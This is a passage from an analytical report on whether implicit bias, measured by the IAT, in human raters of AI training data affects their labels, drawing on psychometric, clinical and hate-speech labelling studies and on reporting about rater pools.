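Suppose a developer observes a correlation of 0.24 between IAT and questionnaire scores in a pool of raters. The IAT has a reliability of 0.5, the average figure for retests, and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8. The product of the two reliabilities is 0.4 and its square root is about 0.63, so the corrected correlation is 0.24/0.63, or about 0.38. Even if both measures captured exactly the same attitude, the developer could expect to observe a correlation of no more than about 0.63, on average.

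The example is hypothetical. The meta-analysis's average of 0.24 already includes a correction, so applying the formula to it would correct for the same error twice. The result also depends on which reliability is used. If the raters took both measures in one sitting, the IAT's internal consistency of about 0.8 might be the better figure, and the corrected correlation would be only 0.30.

In 2025, Jordan Axt and colleagues, who included both optimists and pessimists about implicit measures, estimated a slightly higher correlation of 0.41, using a statistical model that separates attitudes from measurement error. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) objects that the model depends on strong assumptions and that the project included no critic trained in psychometrics. But even a correlation of 0.41 means the two estimated attitudes share only about 17%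 of their variation.

### Why a low correlation does not prove that there are two attitudes

The formula corrects only for random error. It doesn't correct for influences that consistently affect one measure but not the other, such as trouble switching between rules on the IAT or a wish to appear fair on the questionnaire. The correlation can therefore be low even if both measures reflect the same attitude. Ulrich Schimmack estimates that race IAT scores correlate at about 0.45 with racial preferences. If the same preferences explain 60% of the variation in answers to a questionnaire (a correlation of about 0.77), and the measures have nothing else in common, they should correlate at 0.45 × 0.77, or about 0.35, which is very close to Nosek's average.

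A high correlation between the two measures wouldn't prove that there is only one attitude either. A rater who grew up among people who despised a dialect might have acquired both an association and a belief from them. The two could be separate even if raters with stronger associations also tended to have stronger beliefs.

Psychologists have drawn opposite conclusions from similarly weak correlations. In 1934, Richard LaPiere reported that American hosts' stated willingness to accept Chinese guests was almost unrelated to whether they accepted them. By 1969, Allan Wicker had found that attitudes and behaviour rarely correlated above 0.30, which made him doubt that people have stable attitudes. When implicit and explicit measures also correlated weakly, many researchers concluded that people have two kinds of attitude. In both cases, later researchers found that the correlations depended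 heavily on the topic and the method.

### From a gap to a lack of awareness

The rater who read the post about the aunt's cooking as aggressive has a D score of 0.5. Suppose she also says that she has no preference between Black and White people. This gap shows that she is unaware of a preference only if she would have reported it had she known about it, and if the score is accurate, which a single test can't guarantee.

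She may know about her reaction and conceal it. She may also notice it and reject it, which Nosek distinguishes from deception. A White shop owner who feels uneasy about a Black customer might consider the feeling unfair and sincerely report the more positive opinion he endorses. Or the rater may compare herself with a hostile uncle and decide that her own mild preference hardly counts. In all of these cases, the person is aware of the reaction. The 2005 meta-analysis lists five possible reasons for a low correlation, and only one is that people can't observe their own associations. The others are that motives distort people's answers, that something influences what they retrieve from memory, that the methods differ, and that the two measures capture completely independent things.

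Jason Nier tested the role of motives. *Biased by our imaginings* reports that people's answers on the Modern Racism Scale correlated with their race IAT scores when they believed the researchers could accurately assess their true attitudes. This belief gives people a reason to be candid but no new information about themselves, so at least some of them must already have known something relevant about themselves.

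Differences in format matter too, because sorting faces at speed is very different from giving opinions on social policy. Keith Payne, Melissa Burkley and Mark Stokes tested this in 2008 using the affect misattribution procedure, in which people judge an unfamiliar written character shown after a face. They made the explicit test increasingly similar to the implicit one, until the main difference was whether people were supposed to judge the face or the character. As the formats converged, the two tests came to correlate more strongly than in most earlier research. Part of the usual gap therefore comes from differences in format between the tests.

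### Predicting one's own IAT scores

A more direct test of awareness is to ask people what their implicit scores will be. In 2014, Adam Hahn and colleagues showed people pictures of social groups and asked them to predict their results on five IATs, including ones that compared Black, Latino and Asian people with White people. The participants predicted their results accurately in all four studies, whether the researchers described the IAT as a measure of true attitudes or of associations learned from the culture.

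*Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* (Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn, 2022) used a similar design to study gender stereotypes. The 86 participants, nearly all of them students in Germany, first rated how strongly they associated traits such as "rational" and "emotional" with men or women. They learned how an IAT works by trying one about cats and dogs. Then they saw the pictures and words for five gender IATs, predicted their result on each, and took the tests. The correlation between a participant's five predictions and five scores averaged 0.63. When the researchers analyzed predictions and stated stereotypes together, the predictions still predicted the scores almost as well (0.60), but the stated stereotypes no longer added much (0.07). The participants evidently knew something about their associations that they had not expressed in their ratings.

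Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, combined 17 exact replications of the 2014 research and found that people predicted their IAT scores accurately in every one, although Hahn ran or closely supervised them all. In *Awareness and Calibration*, people also predicted their scores on IATs about baked goods, with an average correlation of 0.41 between predicted and actual scores.

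These correlations show that people know the pattern of their own scores, but they are much worse at judging the size of those scores. Suppose one rater predicts D scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three tests and gets 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. A colleague predicts 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and gets 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Both predicted the pattern perfectly, yet the rater who predicted lower scores got higher ones on every test. Goedderz (2023) reports that people systematically underestimate and mislabel their scores, which helps to explain why many are surprised by their results. In a project description published by the DFG, Germany's main research funder, Hahn calls knowledge of one's own reactions introspective self-awareness, and knowledge of how they compare with other people's social self-awareness. A developer who asks raters how biased they are mostly needs them to have social self-awareness, because their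 answers are useful only if they can place themselves relative to one another.

### Introspection or a good guess

People could predict their scores accurately without introspection. Anyone who knows that American society stigmatises Black people more than Asian people can guess that their own scores will follow the same order. Rahmani Azad and colleagues checked this by comparing each person's scores with predictions made by randomly chosen other participants. Other people's predictions were partly accurate, so common knowledge does help, but a person's own predictions were significantly better. People might still be predicting their scores by assuming that their implicit attitudes resemble their explicit ones.

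Adam Morris and Benedek Kurdi ran larger prediction studies in 2023, replacing Hahn's seven-point scale with a 100-point slider. To rule out both shortcuts, they and David Melnikoff then ran eight experiments with 6,794 people (Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris, 2026, *Unconscious mental content in implicit evaluation*). The targets were new to participants, who therefore had no cultural knowledge of them to draw on. The training pushed implicit and explicit evaluations of each target in opposite directions. For example, people who learn that a made-up word stops something pleasant call the word bad when asked, but seeing it repeatedly alongside pleasant things can make it appear good on an implicit test.

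Predictions were then poor or no better than chance, and people often got the direction of the change wrong. *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that explicit evaluations shifted by 0.59 on a standardised scale and implicit ones by 0.22 in the opposite direction. Predictions shifted by 0.37 in the same direction as the explicit evaluations. The association between prediction and score was 0.35 among people whose two evaluations agreed and 0.06 among those whose evaluations conflicted.

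*The Explicit Anchor*, by Nudler, Morris and Kurdi, reports similar results with 3,182 people and made-up words. They propose that people start from their explicit evaluation and adjust it using whatever else they know. When explicit and implicit evaluations conflicted, predictions were worse than chance, as expected if people were following a misleading clue.

Some contrary evidence comes from a conference poster with 204 participants, *Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes* (Andreychik and Bayha, 2025). The researchers flashed a new stimulus 30 times, too briefly for participants to notice it. Those participants accurately predicted their implicit evaluation of it, while participants who had not been exposed to it could not. If the exposures also increased explicit liking of the stimulus, participants could have based their predictions on that.

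The experiments with new targets show that accurate prediction isn't proof of introspection, but they don't show that people are unaware of attitudes they have held for decades. A reaction that a participant acquired ten minutes ago may be too faint to notice, whereas a rater may have felt uneasy about a dialect thousands of times. Still, the predictions failed when explicit and implicit attitudes differed, which is the case that matters most for unconscious bias. A rater who would disown her association has an explicit attitude that differs from her implicit one, so she will mispredict her score if she relies on her explicit attitude.

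The gap may arise partly because people had no reason to pay attention to reactions they could have noticed. In *Facing one's implicit biases*, Hahn and Gawronski found that after people predicted their IAT scores, they reported more bias and more readily acknowledged being racially biased. A wider literature review, *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects* (Gawronski and Corneille, 2024), finds little strong evidence that people are unaware of their attitudes, of where these came from, or of how these affect their behaviour. Asking a rater to predict her IAT score cannot show whether she is unaware of how her attitudes affect her behaviour.

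The second premise is therefore true in a limited sense. A rater's IAT score contains information that her questionnaire answers don't, so a developer can't substitute one for the other. But the evidence doesn't establish that the extra information comes from a separate attitude, or that she is unaware of it.

### What the main theories imply for a careful rater

Theories of the gap differ on what happens when a rater has time to think. Suppose the rater who found the aunt's post aggressive now has five minutes for each post instead of thirty seconds. She also has a written guideline to mark a post as toxic only if it contains a threat, an insult or a slur.

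Timothy Wilson, Samuel Lindsey and Tonya Schooler proposed in 2000 that people can hold two attitudes to the same thing. If the rater learned to look down on AAL as a child and later changed her mind, the new attitude overrides the old one without erasing it. The old attitude still comes to mind automatically, while the new one takes effort to retrieve. Five minutes should be long enough to retrieve it, so her verdicts should mostly match the attitude she reports. But the old attitude can still influence responses that she doesn't see as expressing an attitude. If she thinks she is only checking for threats, it may affect how she reads the post no matter how long she takes. The theory explains how someone can sincerely report one attitude and act on another, although Hofmann and colleagues complain in their review that such theories rarely predict when the two will agree.

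Fazio's MODE model (short for "motivation and opportunity as determinants") explains the gap with a single attitude, which comes to mind automatically. People then adjust their response if they have both the time and a reason to. Implicit measures record the attitude before this adjustment, and explicit measures record it afterwards. This fits the evidence that the measures diverge more when people worry about how they appear to others. It also means that extra time won't help the rater unless she suspects that her attitude is affecting her. A question about how warmly she feels towards Black people makes her think about prejudice, but a toxicity check might not, so she could correct her answer to the questionnaire but not her labels. If she does suspect a problem, she might overcorrect, which could be one reason researchers have found opposite signs for annotators' implicit and explicit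 attitudes. Hofmann and colleagues argue that a single attitude can't easily explain some influences on the gap, because they seem to change how similar the underlying representations are, not just how people report them.

Bertram Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen distinguish two processes instead of two stored attitudes. In the associative process, one idea activates another whether or not the person believes they belong together. In the propositional process, the person turns the resulting feeling into a statement, such as "this post is hostile", and accepts or rejects it depending on whether it fits her other beliefs. Someone can feel disgust at a spider and still reject the claim that spiders are bad. On this account, if the guideline asks whether the post threatens anyone with a specific harm, the rater can see that her unease isn't evidence and disregard it. If the guideline asks whether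 a reader might feel threatened, her unease seems like a good reason to answer yes. More time could make her less biased if she uses it to question the feeling, or more biased if she uses it to find support for the feeling in "ain't playing with y'all".

Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg argued in 2017 that implicit scores reflect situations more than people, an idea they called the "bias of crowds". In their view, a score depends on which associations come to mind easily at the time, and surroundings such as news reports or segregated neighbourhoods affect almost everyone who lives among them. This would explain why one person's score changes so much between tests while a region's average hardly changes and correlates with its racial disparities. The careful rater's labels would then depend on what she had been reading. An hour of abusive posts written in AAL could make a harmless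 post in the same dialect sound hostile, and so could a guideline whose examples of abuse were all in AAL. Extra time would help her only if it brought other associations to mind.

Critics reply that averages would be stable even if bias belonged entirely to individuals. If D scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 and half of their variance is error, the error in an average over 10,000 people is only about 0.003. Two regions whose true averages differ by 0.05 would keep the same order on almost every retest, even though individual scores would still change considerably. Paul Connor and Ellen Evers made this argument in 2020, concluding that implicit bias is probably a property of individuals that the tests measure noisily. Kurdi and Mahzarin Banaji had already defended the study of individual differences in a 2017 commentary. The average of eight IATs is highly reliable over two years, which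 also suggests that people differ in lasting ways. Payne's side can answer that people tend to stay in the same surroundings for two years. A developer could separate the two explanations by having raters exchange queues. Raters should keep their labelling habits if bias belongs mainly to individuals, but should soon label like the queue's previous rater if it comes mainly from the situation.

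## What studies of clinicians found, and how AI raters differ

The third premise requires a rater's implicit associations to change her judgements. It would be false for a rater who associated AAL with hostility but still labelled posts exactly as her colleagues did. Most of the evidence on this premise comes from outside AI, from studies in which psychologists gave people the IAT and checked whether those with higher scores treated members of a group worse. Some of the most detailed studies are of doctors and nurses, but labelling a text differs from treating a patient in ways that could make an implicit bias stronger or weaker.

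### How well IAT scores predict behaviour

Three meta-analyses have pooled this research. In 2009, Greenwald and colleagues reported an average correlation of 0.27 across many kinds of behaviour, including shopping and drug use. For behaviour involving Black and White people, the correlation was 0.24, about twice the figure for self-report.

Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, analysed 46 research reports on racial and ethnic discrimination only. The average correlation with discrimination was 0.14 for the IAT and 0.12 for self-report. In the category closest to rating work, explicit judgements about other people, such as how able a student is or what emotion a face shows, the IAT's correlation was 0.13. Test scores therefore accounted for less than 2% of the variation in those judgements. Tests of liking had a higher correlation (0.16)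 than tests of stereotypes (0.03).

The two teams got different averages mainly because they counted different things. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, explain that the 2009 meta-analysis included only correlations that theory or the original researchers predicted, while Oswald and colleagues (2013) included any measure that arguably captured discrimination. Suppose researchers used a test of liking for Black and White people to predict whether someone would think a Black student better at sport than at academic work. The 2009 team would leave that result out, because liking someone is different from thinking them athletic. The 2013 team also counted 33 correlations with behaviour towards White people alone, which averaged about zero. When Greenwald and colleagues applied the 2009 rule to the 2013 data, the correlation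 for race rose from 0.15 to 0.20.

Both rules are defensible. The narrow one estimates how well a test predicts what it ought to predict, but researchers who have seen a strong correlation can easily find a reason to have expected it. Greenwald and colleagues also concede that theory gives no strong reason to expect no correlation with behaviour towards White people, since a race IAT score depends as much on feelings about White people as on feelings about Black people. The broad rule is closer to the situation of a developer who gives raters one standard test and hopes it will predict whatever labels they produce.

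*Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) pooled far more research, with 217 reports and 36,071 participants, and covered gender, age, sexuality and illness as well as race. Greenwald and Banaji were on this team too. The average correlation between the IAT and behavior was about 0.10, according to Replication Index. After a correction for measurement error, the IAT and self-report each added a little to what the other predicted. That correction involved some guesswork, because only a fifth of the studies reported the internal consistency of their implicit measures and the team filled in plausible values for the rest.

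Kurdi and colleagues consider any single average misleading because results vary so much. They estimate that the correlation in a given study could plausibly be from −0.14 to 0.32. The average was 0.37 in 13 cases with the most suitable methods and 0.02 in six with the least suitable. One helpful feature was comparing behaviour toward two groups instead of measuring it toward one. A developer would therefore learn more by having raters judge the same messages in AAL and in White Mainstream English than by having them judge only AAL posts. But the team identified the helpful features from the same data, so 0.37 is probably higher than a new study would find.

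Of the 75 correlations between IAT scores and judgements that Oswald's team collected from Black–White research, 26 were negative. Young and Kindzierski (2023), in *Reproducibility of Implicit Association Test (IAT)*, take the variation as a sign that there is no relationship. That conclusion is too strong, because the method treats several results from one study as independent, and a weak relationship measured in small samples would produce many negative results anyway.

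The meta-analyses did not find that the IAT predicts spontaneous acts better than deliberate ones, although this is the usual expectation. Kurdi and colleagues found that it predicted behaviour about equally well however much control people had over it. Oswald and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 for subtle behaviour such as posture and tone of voice, with a margin of error that included zero.

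All these correlations describe differences between people. Suppose every rater in a pool had the same association, and it led each of them to mark an extra 5% of harmless AAL posts as toxic. Their IAT scores would not predict their labels, because neither would vary between raters. A weak correlation is therefore compatible with a large shared bias, but it does mean the test is a poor way to identify the raters responsible.

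### Whether small effects matter

Greenwald and colleagues argue that even the lower estimates imply serious discrimination, because a small bias can affect many people at once or the same person many times. Suppose members of one group have a 99% chance of a fair outcome in each decision about them, and members of another group have a 98% chance. This difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.04. After 25 decisions, 78% of the first group but only 60% of the second will have had a fair outcome every time.

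To illustrate the case of many people, they used figures on police stops in New York. They assumed a correlation of 0.148 between officers' race IAT scores and how disproportionately those officers stopped Black people. Under that assumption, if every officer scored one standard deviation below the average instead of one above it, the racial gap would shrink by 9,976 stops a year, or 5.7% of all stops.

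The same arithmetic applies to labels. Suppose raters wrongly mark an average of 10% of harmless AAL posts as toxic, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between raters, and that IAT scores correlate at 0.13 with these error rates. Raters whose IAT scores are one standard deviation above average would wrongly mark about 10.5% of the posts on average, and raters one below would mark about 9.5%. Over a million such posts, replacing the higher-scoring raters with the lower-scoring ones would prevent about 10,000 errors and leave about 95,000.

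The calculation assumes that the association causes the errors. Replication Index criticises Greenwald's side for treating a correlation as an effect. A rater's openly held views, for instance, could raise both her IAT score and her error rate. Experiments that change people's scores could settle this, but the results so far don't favour a causal effect. In Forscher and Lai's (2019) meta-analysis, changes in implicit measures did not account for changes in behaviour. Unreliable measurement could hide such a link, so associations may still affect behaviour.

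Oswald's team replied to the 2015 article in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, arguing that IAT scores explain at most a small fraction of discrimination however the data are analysed. Neither side claims a large correlation. For screening raters, the critics have the stronger case, because a correlation of 0.13 does little to distinguish careful raters from biased ones. If the effect is causal, though, anyone worried about the total number of wrong labels has reason to take Greenwald's argument seriously.

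### What clinicians prescribe

*Implicit bias in healthcare professionals* (FitzGerald and Hurst, 2017) reviewed 42 articles published between 2003 and 2013, and 35 of them reported evidence of implicit bias. Only 17 used an implicit measure, nearly always the Implicit Association Test (IAT). In the other 25, researchers gave clinicians written cases (vignettes) that were identical except for one detail, such as the patient's race, and compared the responses.

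The vignette method resembles rewriting an AAL post in White Mainstream English to see whether the verdict changes. In both cases, a difference shows that the detail mattered, but not that the clinician or rater was unaware of its influence. Researchers infer implicit bias by assuming that most clinicians want to ignore race, and FitzGerald and Hurst acknowledge that the method does not isolate implicit attitudes. The results also vary. In one study, 172 Israeli physicians were less likely to recognise the risk of heart disease in women than in men, and less likely to prescribe women preventive drugs. In another, the patient's social circumstances affected the treatment preferences of 544 American physicians, but race and gender had no significant effect.

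Studies that give clinicians an IAT are more relevant to the third premise. According to FitzGerald and Hurst, every study that looked for a correlation found that clinicians with more implicit bias provided worse care. Ivy Maina and colleagues reached a more mixed conclusion in a 2018 review of 37 studies. Of the fourteen that compared implicit bias with decisions about vignettes or simulated patients, eight found no significant association. The two reviews probably disagree partly because FitzGerald and Hurst stopped searching in March 2013, before several null results came out.

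The best-known positive result comes from a 2007 study in which Alexander Green and colleagues asked 287 trainee doctors in Atlanta and Boston how they would treat a patient who came to an emergency department with signs of a heart attack. A computer randomly assigned each doctor a Black or a White patient. The doctors reported no racial preference, but their average race IAT score was 0.36 in favour of White people. Those with higher scores were more likely to give clot-dissolving drugs to the White patient and less likely to give them to the Black patient. Among doctors who had guessed that the study was about race, however, higher scores went with more treatment for the Black patient. They may have suspected a bias in themselves and corrected for it.

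Adil Haider and colleagues found nothing similar in 2014 among American surgeons who treat trauma and other emergencies. Most of the surgeons had IAT scores that favoured White people, but the scores did not predict their decisions about a series of vignettes. In the same year, Norman Oliver and colleagues reported that physicians' scores did not predict whether they would recommend a knee replacement for a Black or a White patient. One possible explanation is that doctors rely on associations only when a case is unclear, but the studies can't test this because they involved different patients and decisions.

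An implicit measure can also predict one judgement and not another. FitzGerald and Hurst describe a study in which 682 mental health professionals and graduate students took IATs about mental illness. Those with more implicit bias tended to over-diagnose. Those with more explicit bias expected patients to do worse, but did not over-diagnose. Over-diagnosis resembles marking harmless posts as toxic, so a questionnaire might not detect the attitude responsible for that error.

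### How clinicians talk to patients

The evidence about communication is more consistent. All seven studies of real conversations in Maina's review found that clinicians with more implicit bias communicated worse. In one of them, from 2012, Lisa Cooper and colleagues recorded visits between 40 clinicians and 269 patients. Clinicians with higher race IAT scores dominated the conversation more when the patient was Black, and Black patients rated them lower. Arif and Schlotfeldt (2021), in *Gaps in Measuring and Mitigating Implicit Bias in Healthcare*, describe similar results for non-Black cancer specialists. Those with higher scores had shorter, less supportive conversations with Black patients, who then found it harder to remember what the doctor told them.

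In a 2013 study in Denver, Irene Blair and colleagues reported that Black patients rated clinicians with more implicit bias as less patient-centred. In a 2014 study, also in Denver, they found no link between clinicians' implicit bias and their treatment of high blood pressure, whether patients took their medicine, or whether the medicine worked.

The clinical results look stronger than the correlation of 0.07 that Oswald's team found for subtle behaviour, which was measured mostly in laboratories. Researchers can measure a clinician's manner more reliably when they observe her with several patients, which may explain some of the difference. But several of the clinical studies involve only a few dozen clinicians, and journals may have been more willing to publish positive results.

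Recent reviews describe the same split between clinicians' manner and the treatment they give. Alzahrani and Alnezary (2026), in *Addressing implicit bias in pharmacy*, report that pharmacists' manner towards actors posing as patients varied with the actors' apparent ethnicity, even when the service was the same. They also cite a 2024 survey of 407 community pharmacists in Ontario, who showed a moderate implicit preference for White people over Black and Arab people. However, their case that implicit bias harms patients depends heavily on older reviews, including those by FitzGerald and Hurst and by Maina, so it adds little independent evidence.

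The most consistent finding from studies of clinicians concerns how they talk with patients. Most raters do nothing similar, since a rater who labels a post never talks to its author. Clinicians' treatment choices are more like rating, but studies of those choices have produced conflicting results.

### Recruiters, teachers and promotion committees

Recruiters do work that is closer to rating than clinicians' work is, because they judge strangers from a document, and a name may be the only sign of the applicant's group. FitzGerald and Hurst cite a Swedish study in which researchers sent employers CVs with Swedish-sounding and Arab-sounding names. Recruiters who preferred the applicants with Swedish-sounding names had stronger negative implicit attitudes to Arabs. An implicit measure can therefore predict a professional's decisions even when the only cues are written.

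Alberto Alesina, Michela Carlana and colleagues compared the grades that Italian teachers gave with pupils' results on standardised tests, which other people marked without knowing who the pupils were. Teachers gave immigrant children lower grades than Italian children with the same test results. Among mathematics teachers, the gap was larger for those whose IAT scores showed stronger negative associations with immigrants. Literature teachers' IAT scores did not predict their grading, even though marking an essay leaves more room for judgement than marking a sum. A developer therefore can't assume that the most subjective labels are the most vulnerable to bias. Teachers also know their pupils, so some of the gap may reflect effort or behaviour in class.

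Promotion committees usually discuss their decisions, but few raters do. In 2019, Isabelle Régner and colleagues reported on 40 committees that chose scientists for senior research posts in France. They gave the members an IAT that measured how strongly they associated science with men. Committees with stronger associations promoted fewer women, but only if their members did not believe that women in science face external barriers. If raters are similar, their stated views about a dialect may affect errors less by causing them directly than by giving raters a reason to check for them.

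An IAT score may also give the wrong idea of which group an evaluator favours. Jordan Axt and colleagues asked people to accept or reject applicants to an imaginary honour society and found that, on average, participants held Black applicants to a lower standard than White ones. Replication Index's *Anti-Black Bias on the IAT predicts Pro-Black Bias in Behavior* (2019) compares such decisions with scores on a short version of the IAT and finds that the two point in opposite directions. A developer who saw only the scores would correct the labels in the wrong direction.

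### Who rates AI systems

AI companies rarely publish details of their rater pools, and several of the best-documented pools are now a few years old. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, which it announced in January 2022, through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose them partly for how well they recognised sensitive content and how often they agreed with its researchers. Among the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. Anthropic's 2022 preference dataset came mainly from workers in the United States.

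Raters' pay and pace vary widely, as do their nationalities. In January 2023, Time magazine reported on workers in Kenya who labelled violent, hateful and sexual text for OpenAI through a contractor called Sama. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which allows two to four minutes for each. Sama put the number at 70, which allows nearly eight minutes. Later that year, the Washington Post reported that more than 10,000 people in the Philippines did tasks for a platform owned by Scale AI, and that many had trouble getting their pay. In September 2025, the Guardian described American raters of Google's Gemini models who started at $16 an hour and had their time for some tasks cut from 30 minutes to 15. Other data companies recruit doctors, lawyers and scientists at much higher rates.

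AI raters have little in common apart from the job. The trainee doctors in Green's study may resemble a panel of American medical experts who judge a model's health advice, but they are a much weaker guide to how a Kenyan worker on an hourly wage labels hate speech.

### How rating differs from treating patients

The table compares a typical clinician with a typical AI rater. The last column is mostly inference, because the clinical studies did not include AI raters.

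| | Clinician | AI rater | Likely influence on implicit bias in the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person judges | A patient in the room | A text, often written by a model | Weaker |
| Signs of group membership | Face, voice, name, records | Dialect, names, subject matter, or none | Weaker, and absent for many items |
| Time | Minutes, with interruptions | From under a minute to half an hour | Unclear |
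| Interaction | The patient can react and explain | Usually none | Weaker in one way, stronger in another |
| Accountability | Licence, complaints, lawsuits | Spot checks, agreement with others | Probably stronger |
| Number of judgements | Perhaps dozens a day | Up to hundreds a day | No clear change for each judgement, but a larger total effect |
| Discovery of errors | Sometimes, often late | Rarely | Stronger |

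A clinician who sees a patient's face or photograph cannot avoid information about race. Many of the texts that AI raters judge contain no such clue, and a rater's attitude to a group can hardly affect how she labels a recipe or a piece of code. In preference selection, the clue is often in the user's message, which is the same for both answers. In the landlord example, a rater's dislike of the tenant's dialect matters only if the answers differ in dialect or in how they treat the tenant. In safety rating, she may judge a single post written in the dialect, so her dislike can affect the rating directly.

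The evidence on time pressure is thin. In 2016, Tiffani Johnson and colleagues gave emergency trainees a race IAT before and after a shift. Average scores hardly changed, but they were higher after shifts in crowded departments and among doctors who had seen many patients. This might suggest a risk for raters with long queues, but the team measured associations, not how the doctors treated patients. Kurdi and colleagues' meta-analysis gives no reason to expect the IAT to predict rushed judgements better than careful ones.

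AI raters don't interact with the people whose text they label, so they aren't in the setting where clinicians' implicit bias shows most consistently. But they also have less chance to learn that they have misread someone. The person who wrote the post about the aunt's cooking can't tell the rater that it was a compliment, the way a patient who sounds angry can tell a clinician that she is in pain. Nobody has measured which of these two differences affects labels more.

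In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability does most to make people careful when they expect to justify how they reached a decision to someone whose opinion they don't know. When they know that person's opinion, they tend to go along with it. A company that checks raters against approved answers, or against each other, puts them in the second situation. If the approved answers mark AAL as rude, a rater protects her job by marking it the same way.

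Raters also seldom find out that a label was wrong. A clinician who dismisses a patient's chest pain may see the patient return sicker the next day, but nothing comparable happens after a rater marks a harmless post as toxic. It seems reasonable to expect biased habits to last longer without this feedback, but the clinical studies provide no data on this.

### Whether American tests suit raters elsewhere

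The standard race IAT compares Black and White people, which suits studies of American doctors but may measure the wrong attitude in other countries. FitzGerald and Hurst cite a study in which doctors in German-speaking Switzerland made worse treatment decisions for fictional patients from Serbia, whom they probably imagined as White, but not for patients from Ghana. Official statistics in Germany record "migration background" rather than race. In *“Morbus Mediterraneus” and its impact on medical care in Germany*, Pérez Rosal, Faber and Williams (2025) argue that people use this category in practice as a euphemism for race, which makes racism harder to measure. Their paper is conceptual and does not test clinicians' associations.

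Black people are the majority in Kenya, and a Kenyan rater may associate White people with tourists, colonial history or wealth. A score that shows a preference for White faces would mean something different for her than for a White doctor in Boston. Kenyan ethnic groups, such as the Kikuyu and Luo, are more likely to matter in the rater's daily life. In India, caste and religion may matter more than race, as may region, religion and skin tone in the Philippines.

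Researchers can adapt the IAT. In a 2009 paper, Lori Beaman and colleagues used IATs to measure how villagers in West Bengal saw women as leaders. Lars Ivar Oppedal Berge and colleagues included an IAT in their study of ethnic bias among about 1,300 people in Nairobi. The participants showed very little favouritism towards their own ethnic group in games with real money, so even a division that matters locally did not predict unfair behaviour in that setting.

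The right categories also depend on what the rater reads. If a worker in Nairobi or Manila labels posts by Americans, her associations with Black Americans or their dialect matter, while her attitude to a neighbouring ethnic group probably doesn't. She may have picked up these associations from films, music and the news. They could be strong in one rater and almost absent in another. A race IAT with American first names would detect them poorly, since she may not know a name such as "Latonya".

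Before interpreting any scores, a developer would need to check that raters in each country can sort the faces, names or sentences quickly and correctly without the pleasant and unpleasant words. The developer would also need to check that the scores predict labels there, because a correlation from American laboratories doesn't show that they will. A rater in India who labels Hindi posts about Muslims and English posts about Black Americans might need two different tests.

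## Whether raters' attitudes change toxicity and hate-speech labels

The most direct way to test the third premise is to measure raters' attitudes, give them posts to label, and see whether the attitudes predict the labels. Several teams have done this with questionnaires. Only one appears to have used an implicit measure to study hate-speech labels, and its two results are hard to reconcile. Raters who thought more highly of a group marked more posts about that group as hateful, but so did raters whose Implicit Association Test (IAT) scores showed more bias against it.

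### Eight groups and 56 posts

For *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues recruited 1,228 American adults through a survey company, balancing the sample by age, gender, ethnicity and politics. Each participant first rated, on scales from 1 to 8, a typical member of each of eight groups: women, immigrants, Muslims, Jews, communists, liberals, African Americans and gay people. The researchers averaged the ratings for friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness into a warmth score, and used a single rating of intelligence as the competence score.

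The participants then labelled 56 posts from Gab, a lightly moderated social network, seven for each group. The instructions defined hate speech as language that attacks a group's dignity by inciting violence or hatred. Three extra items checked whether participants were paying attention and understood the definition. Two called openly for atrocities, and the third was a dry statistic about refugees. The researchers dropped the 371 people who failed, which left 857.

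Expert annotators had disagreed on all 56 posts, so raters' attitudes could affect these labels more than they would in an ordinary queue, where many items are plainly harmless. Even in the full Gab collection, though, two experts labelling the same post disagreed 30% of the time on average when it mentioned a social group, compared with 13% for other posts.

Participants marked 3% more posts about a group as hateful for each extra point of competence they gave it. Warmth ratings were not significantly related to the labels. The competence figure fell to 1.9% when the researchers put back the people who had failed the checks. These differences are small. If a participant marks three of the seven posts about a group she rates 4 for competence, the model predicts about 3.1 for a similar group she rates 5. Going from the bottom of the scale to the top would raise the number by about 23%, from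 3 to 3.7.

The researchers conclude that people are more alert to hate against groups they consider competent. This could happen without any unconscious association. An insulting post about immigrants may seem hateful to a rater who thinks well of them, and harsh but fair to one who thinks less of them. Both raters would be applying opinions they had just given on a questionnaire. The paper's other two studies infer stereotypes from patterns in large collections of text, so they don't test what individual raters think.

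### The IAT result in the supplement

The participants also took an IAT, which the team describes only in the preprint's supplement. Each person took one of eight versions, some comparing groups of people, such as Black and White or gay and straight, and others comparing religions or ideologies, such as Islam and Christianity or communism and capitalism. About 150 people took each version, or about 1,200 in all. That is close to the number recruited and well above the 857 who passed the checks, so the team probably tested some people who had failed them. The supplement doesn't specify which sample the analysis used.

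Inattentive raters could weaken a real relationship between IAT scores and hate labels or create a false one. A rater who presses keys at random gets an IAT score near zero and marks about half the posts as hateful. If attentive raters tend to score above zero and mark more than half the posts as hateful, adding random responders to the sample makes hate labels appear to rise with IAT scores.

The analysis found that people with more implicit bias against a group marked more posts about it as hateful. The coefficient was 0.09, with a standard error of 0.027. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues describe this as a 0.1% increase in hate labels for each point on the IAT, but that is a mistake. They used Poisson regression, which models the logarithm of a count, so the coefficient has to be converted back:

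expected labels after a one-point rise = e^0.09 × expected labels before it ≈ 1.09 × expected labels before it

The increase is therefore about 9%, with a range of roughly 4% to 15% based on the standard error. The researchers did the same conversion correctly for competence, turning a coefficient of 0.03 into 3%.

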